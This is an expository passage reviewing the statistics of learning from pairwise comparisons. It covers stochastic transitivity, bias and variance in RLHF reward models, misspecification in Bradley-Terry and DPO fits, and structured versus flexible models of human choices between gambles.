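A more flexible model isn't always slower to learn. In *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) drop the assumption that each item has a score. They assume only that the items have a true order, and that if A ranks above B, A's chance of beating any third item is at least as high as B's. This condition, called strong stochastic transitivity, holds in the Bradley-Terry model and in many models that no set of scores can reproduce.

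They give an example with four cars, with fuel economies of 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. If one car is at least 10 kilometres per litre more economical than the other, buyers always choose it. Otherwise, they usually choose the more comfortable car. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8. If scores explained these choices, the score gap between cars 1 and 2 would be larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. The gap between cars 1 and 3 would then be larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4, so car 1 would beat car 3 more often than car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8, while car 2 always beats car 4 because it is 12 kilometres per litre more economical.

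With one comparison for each pair of n items, the average squared error of the estimated choice probabilities is of order 1/n for models that give each item a score. For the whole transitive class, Shah and colleagues prove that the best possible error is between order 1/n and order log²(n)/n. The log²(n) factor is about 21 for n = 100, so it isn't negligible for short lists, but it grows slowly.

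The larger class increases the error very little. Suppose first that we know the true order. If we arrange the table of choice probabilities in that order, the probabilities rise steadily along each row and fall steadily down each column. Neighbouring entries therefore tend to be similar, so we can average over them to remove noise, which reduces the error to about 1/n, apart from logarithms. We also have to learn the order. There are n! possible orders, but the logarithm of n! is only about n log n, so choosing between them with about n²/2 comparisons adds an error of order log(n)/n. Models with scores also have an error of about 1/n, because they estimate n scores from the same n²/2 comparisons.

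Without the condition on third items, we assume only that the higher-ranked item wins more than half the time, so its probability of winning can be anywhere between 1/2 and 1 for each pair. We can then infer almost nothing about one pair from another, and Shah and colleagues show that the worst-case error is nearly as large as with no assumptions.

Fitting the larger class takes more computation. The method that achieves the near-optimal rate searches over every possible order, and even 20 items have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. A fast alternative, singular value thresholding, treats the results as a matrix, keeps its strongest patterns and discards the rest as noise. Its worst-case error for n items is of order 1/√n. Ignoring constants, that is 0.1 for 100 items, compared with 0.01 for a model that gives each item a score, if its assumptions hold. If every pair has a clear favourite, an algorithm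 that avoids the full search achieves nearly 1/n, but it was too slow for Shah and colleagues to include in their simulations. They left open whether any fast method could achieve nearly 1/n for the whole class.

The result also depends on dense comparisons. If labellers compare each item with only c others on average, the upper bound becomes log²(n)/c. In language data c is typically 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Transitivity is therefore more useful for ranking a fixed list, such as chatbots in an arena, than for scoring individual responses.

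### Constants, pretrained features and dependent labels

These rates predict how the error changes with d, k and N better than they predict how many labels a project needs. With 40 relevant features out of 4,096 and reward gaps of at most 1, Yao and colleagues' bound for the ℓ1 penalty, including its constants, guarantees a squared error below 1 only after about 2.5 million comparisons. A model that predicted a gap of zero for every pair would already have a squared error of at most 1. Yet the penalty improved accuracy in their experiments with a few thousand comparisons or fewer. Actual constants can be much smaller than the proven ones. In Shah and colleagues' simulations of separate scores with well-chosen pairs, the error was never more than about 9 times n²/N.

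The linear theory also assumes frozen features and a reward that is exactly a weighted sum of them. Developers usually train the whole network, which may have billions of parameters. If we used that number as d, with 50,000 comparisons, d/N would be in the tens of thousands and the model should learn nothing. Such models do learn, so the number of parameters is the wrong measure of how much the model must learn from the labels. If the reward varies along only a few directions in the pretrained features, the effective d could be far smaller than even the number of features. We can't calculate the effective d for a particular model from the theory, so measured learning curves are a better guide to how many labels to buy.

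Real labels are also less independent than the proofs require. To train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, labellers ranked several responses to each prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, but the pairs share responses and come from one person's judgement. Zhu and colleagues show that fitting the pairs still works, though N in their bound is the number of rankings, not pairs. They also show that with enough data, fitting the whole ranking at once gives more precise weights than splitting it.

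Labels from the same person reflect that person's tastes, even across different prompts, so they are not independent. Suppose 500 people give 100 labels each, and any two labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.05. For estimating an average, the standard correction for clustered samples is to divide the 50,000 labels by 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, which leaves the equivalent of about 8,400 independent labels. Hiring more people and asking each for fewer labels would recover much of the difference.

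## When is a simpler reward model the better choice?

A simple reward model does better than a flexible one when there are too few comparisons to estimate the flexible model's extra weights well. Noisy labels increase the number of comparisons the flexible model needs to outperform the simple one. In many cases, though, a flexible model with a penalty on its weights does better than both the simple model and the flexible model without a penalty.

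### The crossing point

The excess log-loss of about d/(2N) from the previous section has a short derivation. Take a single weight, and let I be the average information that one comparison gives about it. After N comparisons, the variance of the estimated weight is 1/(N × I). Near its minimum, the log-loss rises by ½ × I × (error)² when the weight is slightly wrong, so the expected rise is

½ × I × 1/(N × I) = 1/(2N)

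The information cancels, so every weight costs the same, and k weights cost k/(2N).

Now suppose that a simple model has k₁ weights and loses a further b to bias, while a flexible model has k₂ weights and no bias. They do equally well when k₁/(2N) + b = k₂/(2N), which gives

N = (k₂ − k₁) / (2b)

With k₁ = 10, k₂ = 500 and b = 0.01, the flexible model overtakes the simpler one at 24,500 comparisons. A bias of 0.01 nats (the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms) is the extra loss from predicting 50% on pairs where people split 57 to 43.

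If 20% of the labels flip at random, the 57–43 split becomes 54–46 in the labels, and predicting 50% adds only 0.0036 to the loss. Estimating the weights still adds k/(2N), so the crossing point moves to about 68,000 comparisons. Scoring the models against people's true preferences gives the same crossing point. The loss from bias is then still 0.01, but each label keeps only 36% of its information, so estimating each weight adds 2.8 times as much loss. These figures are for near-ties, and the crossing point moves further when reward gaps are larger.

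The example uses invented numbers and standard large-sample theory, so it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't predict the crossing point for any real reward model. The formula also requires many more comparisons than weights. With 500 weights and 1,000 comparisons, it gives an excess loss of 0.25, but the true excess loss could be far higher, because 500 weights could reproduce all 1,000 labels about half the time even if the labels were coin flips.

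When some set of weights reproduces every label, the data are *separable*, and the best-fitting weights are infinite, like the score of an item that wins all its comparisons. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes this to binary labels, which set the target probability for the chosen response at 1. As the weights grow during fitting, a single held-out label that the model considers unlikely can increase the held-out loss by almost any amount.

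### Penalties and priors

A ridge penalty adds (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights) to the total loss. If it applies only to the 490 extra weights, λ = 0 gives the flexible model and a very large λ gives the simple one. For values in between, the penalty multiplies each estimated weight by about h/(h + λ), where h = N × I is the total information about that weight. It therefore barely shrinks weights that the data determine well and shrinks poorly determined ones almost to zero.

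The penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The best λ is one over the typical squared size of the true weights. At that value, each weight adds h/(h + λ) × 1/(2N) to the error, including the bias from shrinking it.

The table continues the example, assuming that the features are uncorrelated and that the 490 extra weights contribute equally to the 0.01 that the simple model misses.

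| Comparisons | Excess loss, 10 weights | Excess loss, 500 weights | Excess loss, 500 weights with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.011 | 0.050 | 0.009 |
| 24,500 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

At the crossing point, the penalty halves the excess loss of both models. The formula k/(2N) is wrong for a strongly regularised fit, because at 5,000 comparisons the 490 penalised weights add only as much excess loss as 83 unpenalised ones. Nobody knows the best λ in advance, so developers try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out comparisons. With a few dozen labels that choice is unreliable, and a simple model may be safer. If a handful of features account for everything the simple model misses, an ℓ1 penalty suits the problem better than ridge.

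A Gaussian process puts the prior on the reward function rather than on a list of weights. It assumes that similar items have similar rewards, and a *length scale* sets how quickly the similarity fades. For example, if a robot's reward depends on its speed, a common choice of prior with a length scale of 1 metre per second gives a correlation of 0.995 between the rewards at speeds 0.1 apart, so a comparison at one speed is informative about the other. With a length scale of 0.1, the correlation is 0.61, and the fit can follow much finer changes but needs more labels. Far from any labelled item, the prediction returns to the prior average and its uncertainty is high. Exact computation time grows with the cube of the number of data points, so the method is best suited to small datasets.

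Priors also prevent infinite reward gaps. The loss in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) includes a penalty for departing from a prior. As the predicted probability of the chosen response approaches 1, the penalty's pull towards a smaller gap grows in inverse proportion to the remaining distance from 1, so the best fit always has finite gaps. The paper calls this a guarantee against over-optimisation, meaning probabilities that converge to 1. The reward model can still confidently prefer the wrong response.

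### What a misspecified model converges to

With more labels, a biased model settles on the best approximation it can express, but "best" depends on which pairs people compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that with unlimited data the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

the average over compared pairs of KL(true choice probability ‖ fitted choice probability)

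The KL divergence is the extra log-loss from predicting the fitted probability instead of the true one. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the model can represent the true probabilities, every KL term can be zero and the mix of pairs doesn't affect the fit. Otherwise, the fit trades accuracy on rare pairs for accuracy on common ones.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it uses the Bradley-Terry loss, so the example also describes a reward model with one weight, θ, whose scores for three responses must be θ, −θ and 0.

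| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Fit when 50 of 60 comparisons are A against C | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Fit when all three pairs are equally common | −0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |

The correct order is B, A, C, but no value of θ produces it. When most comparisons are between A and C, the model correctly ranks A above C but puts B last. When all pairs are compared equally often, it ranks B first but puts C above A.

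A held-out test from the same source would not reveal the problem. On new comparisons with the same unbalanced mix of pairs, the fit that ranks B last is 64% accurate, while the fit that ranks B first is only 36% accurate. Developers who want the best response to come first would need test comparisons with a different mix of pairs.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever the Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting rewards depend on how the responses were sampled. Combining labels from people with different tastes can cause this mismatch. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which of two other responses DPO prefers, even with unlimited data.

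Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley-Terry model always holds when, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come independently from two fixed distributions. Developers can arrange this by having a strong language model write every winner and a weak one write every loser. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio between the strong model's probability of writing it and the weak model's. If the strong model is three times as likely to write a response, its reward is log 3, or about 1.1.

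Such a reward model is well specified, but it measures resemblance to the strong model's writing rather than what people value. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the comparisons may teach the model about format and refusals but not about subtle untruths.

### When the wrong structure does worse than chance

A restrictive assumption can also fail badly when people choose from more than two responses. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model assumes *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), which means that the odds between two responses don't depend on the other options. Suppose 60% of people like long answers and 40% like short ones, and they choose from three long answers and one short one. Each long answer gets 20% of the choices and the short one gets 40%. A model that assumes IIA gives the short answer the highest reward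 and predicts that it beats a long one in 67% of pairs, but only 40% of people prefer it to a long one.

*RLHF and IIA* (2023) trained reward models on the choices of simulated annotators, most of whom favoured responses from GPT-4 over those from GPT-3.5. A model trained on pairs picked the preferred response in about 70% of test cases. One trained on choices among four responses did worse than random guessing and tended to score GPT-3.5's responses higher. The experiment shows that a reward model with a simple structure can be worse than no model, but because the annotators were simulated, it can't show how often real people violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) this severely.

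When labels are scarce, a better assumption about how people judge behaviour can help. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared two such assumptions using human comparisons from a delivery task. On small training sets, assuming that people judge behaviour by how far it falls short of the best available choices led to near-optimal behaviour more often than assuming that they judge it by its total reward.

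### Reducing variance without removing the bias

Developers may keep a misspecified reward model because it takes little compute and is easy to optimise against. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), a way to fit such a model more precisely.

VRPO first trains a flexible auxiliary model to predict choices. It then fits the simple reward model by minimising

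(loss on the labelled comparisons) − (loss the auxiliary model expects on those pairs) + (loss it expects on newly generated pairs)

The new pairs need no human labels, so a language model can generate as many as we want. If the same model generated the labelled responses, the last two terms cancel on average. In any one sample they differ by chance, and the difference corrects for having drawn too many pairs of one kind.

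If the model is misspecified, the fit depends on the mix of pairs, so chance variation in the mix adds to the fit's variance, whereas a well-specified model converges to the same answer for any mix. This is why, in the main theorems, VRPO lowers both the variance of the fitted parameters and the reward lost by the resulting policy under misspecification, but brings no large-sample gain when the model is correct.

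In the three-response example, with the pairs drawn at random in equal proportions, the mix of pairs accounts for about 15% of the variance in θ, and the randomness of people's choices accounts for the rest. A perfect auxiliary model would remove that 15%, which would reduce the variance as much as collecting about 18% more labels. The fit would still converge to −0.43 and rank C above A, because VRPO doesn't change what the model converges to.

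On the helpfulness and harmlessness dataset from Bai and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, used in place of a human judge, preferred VRPO's responses to those of nine other methods in 53% to 98% of cases. These win rates compare finished language models, so they don't show how much of the gain came from lower variance in the reward. VRPO also relies on an auxiliary model, which has to learn from the same labels. If that model is accurate enough to help a lot, developers could arguably use it directly, but Ye and colleagues respond that more complex preference models can take a lot of resources and slow down training.

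### Ratings or differences between ratings

When people rate each response on a numerical scale, developers can train a reward model to fit either the ratings themselves (a *pointwise* loss) or the differences between them (a *pairwise* loss). Earlier experiments comparing the two had mixed results. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied when each method should perform better.

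The true reward may be the sum of a part the model can express and a shift that depends only on the prompt. For instance, people might rate every answer to a tedious question two points lower. The shift cancels when we subtract two ratings for the same prompt, but a pointwise model has to fit it and may distort its weights trying to.

Let Nₓ be the number of prompts, N the total number of ratings, d the number of features, σ² the noise variance and R the largest possible rating. For linear rewards, the bounds on the squared error of the fitted reward, after subtracting its average for each prompt, are of order

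pointwise: ε + εₓd/Nₓ + ε_z d/Nₓ² + (εₐ + σ²)d/N + R²α₀²d/N²

pairwise: σ²d_C/N + R²α_C²d_C/N²

ignoring logarithms. Here ε is the squared error that remains with unlimited data because the features can't express the shift. The other three ε terms describe how that error interacts with the features, and all four are zero if the features can express the full reward. The number d_C counts only the directions in which responses to the same prompt differ, so it is at most d.

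The α terms measure how extreme the most unusual response (α₀) or pair (α_C) is compared with a typical one. Lee and colleagues give an example with one feature, which equals 2 with probability p and 1 otherwise. If p = 0.01, only 2% of random pairs differ on the feature, so the other 98% contain no information about its weight. Every individual rating is informative, because the model assumes that a response with a feature value of 1 has a reward equal to the weight. For this p, α_C² is about 13 times α₀². In their opposite example, a rare feature depends only on the prompt, so subtracting one response's features from the other's removes it, and the pairwise term is smaller.

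When there is no prompt-level shift, a sharper version of the pointwise bound has a leading term no larger than that of the pairwise bound. The pairwise loss is therefore mainly useful for removing bias, and it can increase variance when informative pairs are rare.

Simulations with 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt support this. Without a prompt-level shift, the pointwise loss led to better response choices than the pairwise loss in every run where the data contained some informative pairs. When only about 4% of pairs were informative, the pairwise loss overtook it as the shift grew.

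Lee and colleagues also fitted linear scorers to 3,072 frozen features from a small Llama model, using 800 training prompts. With at least 64 rated responses per prompt, scorers trained with the pairwise loss lost significantly less reward on new prompts. With 512 responses per prompt, they lost 10% to 24% less. But 64 responses on each of 800 prompts requires 51,200 ratings, and the pairwise loss had no consistent advantage with fewer responses per prompt. The ratings came from three existing reward models, not people, so the experiment doesn't capture how human raters' standards drift, which is a common reason for preferring comparisons.

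These results are about numerical differences, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the Bradley-Terry loss, which uses only the winner. Recording only the winner discards information, and *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) suggests that this can be a serious disadvantage. In a simple case where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ratings and comparisons are similarly biased, ratings need fewer samples as long as their noise variance is at most 4.

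A variance of 4 means a typical error of two points on a one-point scale. Comparisons are also noisy under the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1, since the best possible response beats the worst only 73% of the time. Near a tie, a comparison provides 0.25 units of information, the same as a measurement of the gap with a variance of 1/0.25 = 4. The statistical case for comparisons therefore depends on people being less biased, or much more consistent, when they compare than when they rate.

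### Does training on attribute ratings lower the variance?

Adding a second kind of label can also reduce variance. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train one network with two linear heads. The first learns an overall reward from comparisons, and the second predicts ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity. Both heads use the same features, so the ratings also affect the overall reward.

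The proof adds up the Fisher information from the ratings. Ratings that depend on the same network parameters can only add information, so the variance of the estimated parameters falls. It then sets the bias to "approximately 0", on the grounds that the network is large enough and training works well, so the lower variance means a lower error.

We can test that assumption against their results. The table shows how accurately reward models built on the two-billion-parameter Gemma predict held-out comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large preference dataset. In both columns, the joint model used the same attribute ratings of the roughly 20,000 responses in HelpSteer2.

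| Reward model | 40,000 comparisons | 400,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head on a frozen network | 63.9% | 63.8% |
| Whole network trained | 68.8% | 72.1% |
| Whole network, with a text-generation penalty | 71.3% | 73.8% |
| Whole network, trained jointly on attribute ratings | 72.9% | 76.0% |

The frozen model does no better with 400,000 comparisons than with 40,000, so almost all of its gap to the fully trained network at 400,000 is bias. It is already too simple for this task at 40,000. The fully trained network is still improving, as we would expect if variance matters, but that improvement doesn't show that its bias is zero.

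Joint training adds 4.1 percentage points of accuracy with 40,000 comparisons and 3.9 with 400,000. If it worked only by reducing variance, the gain should have nearly disappeared with the larger dataset. The proof relies on theory in which variance is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. Assuming that the accuracy lost to variance shrinks at the same rate, the baseline's improvement from 68.8% to 72.1% implies that variance lowered its accuracy by about 3.7 points with the smaller dataset and 0.4 with the larger one. Eliminating variance would therefore add only about 0.4 points with 400,000 comparisons, a tenth of the observed gain.

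The attribute ratings therefore probably changed what the network converges to, perhaps by giving it features that comparisons alone don't teach. Large networks may also learn at a rate slower than 1/N, which would leave more variance, but the proof would not apply in that case either. The results are much stronger evidence that joint training works than they are for the proposed explanation of why it works.

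Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight on the attribute ratings. At ten times the default weight, the overall reward did slightly worse than the baseline on RewardBench. The ratings may have pulled the shared features away from those that best predict overall preference, which would be bias. Too much weight on noisy ratings can also raise the variance, so this test doesn't show whether bias or variance caused the drop.

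### Models large enough to fit every label

The bias-variance trade-off suggests that error on new data rises once a model is too flexible for its training data. In some other machine-learning problems, this error peaks when the model is just large enough to fit every training label, then falls again as the model grows, a pattern called *double descent*. *Benign overfitting* occurs when a model fits every noisy label and still predicts well on new data. Either effect would weaken the case for small reward models if it occurred in reward modeling.

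No published study appears to have shown double descent or benign overfitting in reward models. In the simulations by Luo and colleagues, the loss did not fall again at the largest network sizes.

Common training practice also makes both effects hard to observe. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) built a reward model from a 72-billion-parameter language model and got the best results from a single pass through the comparisons. A model that sees each label only once has little chance to memorise it, so stopping early limits flexibility in much the same way as a ridge penalty. The success of very large reward models is therefore not evidence that fitting every noisy label is harmless.

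## Do structured models of choice beat flexible ones on small sets of human decisions?

With data on a few hundred gambles, a good psychological theory predicts people's choices far better than a flexible model given only the prizes and probabilities. Flexible models that build on the theory do better still. With data on about 10,000 gambles, a neural network can predict choices on similar gambles well without the theory, but economic models with a few parameters can still predict better on gambles unlike those in the data.

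### Theories of how people choose between gambles

Most people choose $0 for certain over a coin toss that wins or loses $100, although both options are worth the same on average. Researchers have studied such choices for over 70 years. A few numbers describe each gamble completely, so a theory and a flexible model can both use all the information people saw.

Expected utility theory gives each prize a utility, multiplies it by the prize's probability and adds up the results. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979, also lets people treat losses differently from gains and misjudge probabilities. BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) assumes instead that people compare expected values and also imagine a few outcomes. A person prefers gamble A to gamble B if

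(difference in estimated expected value) + (difference in average imagined outcome) + noise > 0

Some imagined outcomes follow the real odds, while others reflect biases, such as expecting the worst or treating all outcomes as equally likely. BEAST's five parameters set how much simulated people vary, and *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) uses the same five values for a whole population. For example, one value is 3, so each simulated person imagines one, two or three outcomes.

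### Two prediction competitions

The organisers of the 2015 and 2018 Choice Prediction Competitions (CPC15 and CPC18) published people's choices for some pairs of gambles and asked entrants to predict the choices for others. Each person chose between the two gambles in a pair 25 times, in five blocks. Entrants predicted the share of choices that went to each gamble in each block, and the organisers scored the predictions by mean squared error. The training data covered 90 pairs in CPC15 and 210 in CPC18, or 450 and 1,050 shares.

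*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) compares the following models on the two competitions. The last row is the paper's own method.

| Model | Input | Squared error, CPC15 | Squared error, CPC18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Raw gambles | 0.0739 | |
| Random forest | Raw gambles | 0.0613 | |
| Neural network | Features based on BEAST | 0.0181 | |
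| Random forest | Features based on BEAST | 0.0087 | 0.0068 |
| BEAST alone | Raw gambles | 0.0099 | 0.0070 |
| Competition winner | Varies | 0.0088 | 0.0057 |
| Neural network pretrained on BEAST | Raw gambles | 0.0053 | 0.0048 |

In CPC15, the first network's predicted shares were typically off by 27 percentage points, while BEAST's were off by 10. *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (Noti, Levi and colleagues, 2016) used the psychological properties behind BEAST as features for a standard learning algorithm, which then outperformed all the other learning-based models in the competition. Much of the flexible models' difficulty was therefore in finding useful features from so few examples.

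*On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* notes that the organisers made sure to include the choices that prospect theory explains, so their omission can't explain BEAST's win. Even with those choices included, no model based on prospect theory reached the top ten.

In CPC18, only one of the 20 entries used no behavioural theory, and it came 16th. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) measures each entry by its *equivalent number of observations*, the number of people whose average choice would predict the next person's choice as well as the entry does. The winner, which combined BEAST with machine learning, scored 23.7, and the entry without behavioural theory scored 15.2. An entry built on BEAST without machine learning came second with 22.7, not significantly worse than the winner.

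One theory-free entry is weak evidence about theory-free models in general. The organisers had also published BEAST's code, so every team could easily use it, and few had a reason to spend weeks building a model without it.

### A theory has to be a good one

Plonsky and colleagues also compared BEAST with older theories on gambles with known odds and no feedback. They tested each theory on 48 pairs of gambles, first on its own and then as an extra input to a random forest.

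| Theory | Worth alone, in people | Worth as an input to a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| Prospect theory with random variation in choices | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Decision by sampling | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Prospect theory without random variation | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.6 | 3.7 |

The priority heuristic predicted people's choices less accurately than copying one other person's choices would have. Much of prospect theory's error came from assuming that everyone makes the same choice. Allowing for random variation reduced prospect theory's squared error from 0.141 to 0.020, a much larger reduction than the random forest then provided. In reward models, the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model likewise allows for random variation in choices.

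The gap between BEAST and the other theories is harder to interpret because Plonsky and colleagues fitted BEAST to more data. Its training set included choices after feedback and choices with unknown odds, while the other theories were fitted only to 182 pairs of the kind used in the test.

### Teaching a network the theory first

For CPC15, Bourgin and colleagues generated about 100,000 new pairs of gambles and used BEAST to predict how often people would choose each option. They trained a network to reproduce these predictions, then fine-tuned it on the human data in very small steps so that it kept most of what it had learned. They call the result a *cognitive model prior*. It works much like a ridge penalty, except that it keeps the fit close to BEAST's predictions instead of shrinking it towards zero.

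On CPC15, the typical error fell to 7 percentage points. On CPC18, the squared error was 31% lower than BEAST's and 16% lower than the winner's. The lead over the winner is uncertain because CPC18's test set contains only 60 pairs, and Bourgin and colleagues found that BEAST's error varied widely even between random samples of 210 pairs. They also searched about 20,000 network settings for one that did well across their datasets, which may make the results look slightly better than they would on new data.

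To find out how useful the theory remains as the data grows, the researchers collected a much larger dataset, choices13k. It contains 242,879 judgements by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers on 13,006 pairs of gambles. They trained networks on different shares of the data, with and without the BEAST pretraining, and tested them on the 20% of pairs they set aside.

| Share of training set | Approximate pairs of gambles | Approximate judgements | Reduction in squared error from pretraining on BEAST |
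|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1,900 | 0.023 (from 0.039 to 0.016) |
| 25% | 2,600 | 49,000 | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 97,000 | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 146,000 | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 194,000 | 0.00002 (from 0.00947 to 0.00945) |

Pretraining more than halved the error with 100 pairs but made almost no difference with 10,400. With 4% of the human data, or about 400 to 500 pairs, the pretrained network had a lower error than a random forest trained on the full training set.

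The two networks may have converged because there was little left to learn. In Plonsky and colleagues' comparison, BEAST had a squared error of 0.0100 and predicted about as well as the average of 15 people's choices, which implies that individuals' choice rates vary around the group average with a variance of about 0.15. In choices13k, about 16 people judged each pair. If they vary as much, sampling noise adds about 0.15/16 = 0.009 to the squared error, nearly all of the 0.0095 that both networks reached. Even the gain of 0.0009 at 25% of the data could therefore be a large part of the error that a better model could remove.

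This method needs a theory that can label any new example. Researchers can generate any number of gambles and compute BEAST's prediction for each, but no comparable formula predicts which of two essays people will prefer.

The same approach has worked outside decision-making. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) pretrained a network on a Bayesian theory of how people learn concepts, then fine-tuned it on people's answers. Fine-tuning improved its predictions of their answers for 11 concepts left out of the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned network was no better at finding the correct rule, so it had learned how people answer, including their mistakes.

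### Using the theory as an input

*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a theory can still be useful when data are plentiful, whereas the results on choices13k suggest that it is useful only while data are scarce. The paper's model, BEAST-GB, which won CPC18, trains a gradient boosting algorithm on the raw gambles, features based on BEAST's assumptions, and BEAST's own predictions. The algorithm adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. On two large datasets, BEAST-GB predicted choices more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data and dozens of behavioural models. It also generalised well to experimental settings absent from its training data, where it was more accurate than using people's observed choices in one setting to predict choices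 in another.

The difference may arise because Bourgin and colleagues used BEAST only to set the network's starting weights, which later training can overwrite. BEAST-GB keeps BEAST's prediction as an input however much data there is, so the trees have only small corrections to learn. In CPC18, the winner's predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, so BEAST accounts for about 93% of their variation. Removing either the theoretical features or BEAST's predictions made the model worse.

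How much a flexible model can improve predictions depends on what the theory misses. In an experiment in *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), people guessed which of two cages a sample had come from. A model with four parameters predicted their guesses about as well as deeper networks with far more. Its inputs were the prior odds and the strength of the evidence, the two quantities a perfect reasoner would use, so there was little room for the deeper networks to improve on it.

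A structured model predicted choices less well than flexible ones in the Horizon Task, in which people choose repeatedly between two options and learn how much reward each gives. In *Random Exploration is Random* (2026), a small logistic model had a log-loss of 0.54, while seven kinds of network had losses between 0.43 and 0.48. The small model treats any pattern it can't express as random choice. Some of what looks like label noise under a simple model may therefore be model bias, which more labels would not remove.

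Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, reviews a measure of how much a model misses, called *completeness*:

(baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

A model that is no better than a naive baseline scores 0, and one that predicts as well as possible from the same inputs scores 1. Researchers often use a flexible algorithm to estimate the lowest achievable error. In such comparisons, economic models score close to 1 when predicting the value people place on gambles with two or three outcomes and known odds. They score far below 1 for gambles with unknown odds, first moves in simple games and choices between pairs of gambles.

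Sometimes a structured model predicts worse than a flexible one mostly because it lacks one feature. Liang describes a study by Hirasawa and colleagues in which a standard model of repeated play was only about 30% complete. The important features in the most predictive algorithm showed that players grouped their actions into two classes and avoided repeating a class. Once the researchers added recent choices from the same class to the standard model, it predicted as well as the algorithm.

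### Predicting choices in a new experiment

The test gambles in the competitions resembled the training gambles. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when the training and test gambles come from different experiments. The data covered 44 groups of people from 14 papers, averaging about 2,750 observations per group. People stated the sure payment they considered as good as a gamble, called its *certainty equivalent*, instead of comparing gambles.

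When the training and test data came from the same group, the flexible models were slightly more accurate. A random forest and a kernel regression each had lower errors than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory, which has four parameters, had 1.06 times the random forest's error, and expected utility, which has one, had 1.21 times.

To measure transfer, Andrews and colleagues fitted each model to one group and tested it on another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs of groups. They divided the model's error by the lowest error any model achieved when fitted directly to the test group. A ratio of 1 means the transferred model predicted as well as the best model fitted to the test group. The 5th and 95th percentiles of this ratio were 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory, and 1.02 and 6.42 for the random forest. Both could transfer well, but the random forest's failures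 were much worse.

These percentiles also give a forecast for a group that nobody has studied yet. If the new group comes from the same population of experiments as the first n, and the model learns from r of them, the range between the (1 − τ) and τ percentiles contains its error with a probability of at least

2τ(n − r)/(n + 1) − 1

With n = 44, r = 1 and τ = 0.95, the guarantee is about 81%. It is below 90% because it accounts for having observed only 44 groups.

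The random forest did worse mainly because of changes in the gambles rather than in the people. In one of the papers, groups from 30 countries valued almost exactly the same 27 gambles, and the economic and flexible models had nearly identical transfer errors. A new population may be more or less cautious than the old one, but that affects every model in much the same way.

Andrews and colleagues give a simple example of why new gambles are harder for flexible models. Suppose the only training example is a 50% chance of $10, which people value at $3. The test gamble pays $20 with 10% probability and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility theory, fitted to the first answer, predicts just under $11 for the test gamble. A decision tree fits the first answer equally well but predicts $3 for every gamble, because it assumes no relationship between prizes.

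In three of the 44 groups, the prizes were fixed and only the probabilities varied. The random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's in the 129 tests where the models were trained on one of these groups, and about 1.4 times in the other tests.

Prospect theory's advantage on new gambles comes more from the relationships it assumes between prizes, probabilities and values than from having few parameters. Liang reports that the theory is quite flexible for gambles with two outcomes. It scores 0.28 on a scale where 0 means that a model can fit any pattern and 1 means that it fits random patterns no better than a simple baseline. The usual explanation, that flexible models learn the quirks of their training data, therefore doesn't fit these results well.

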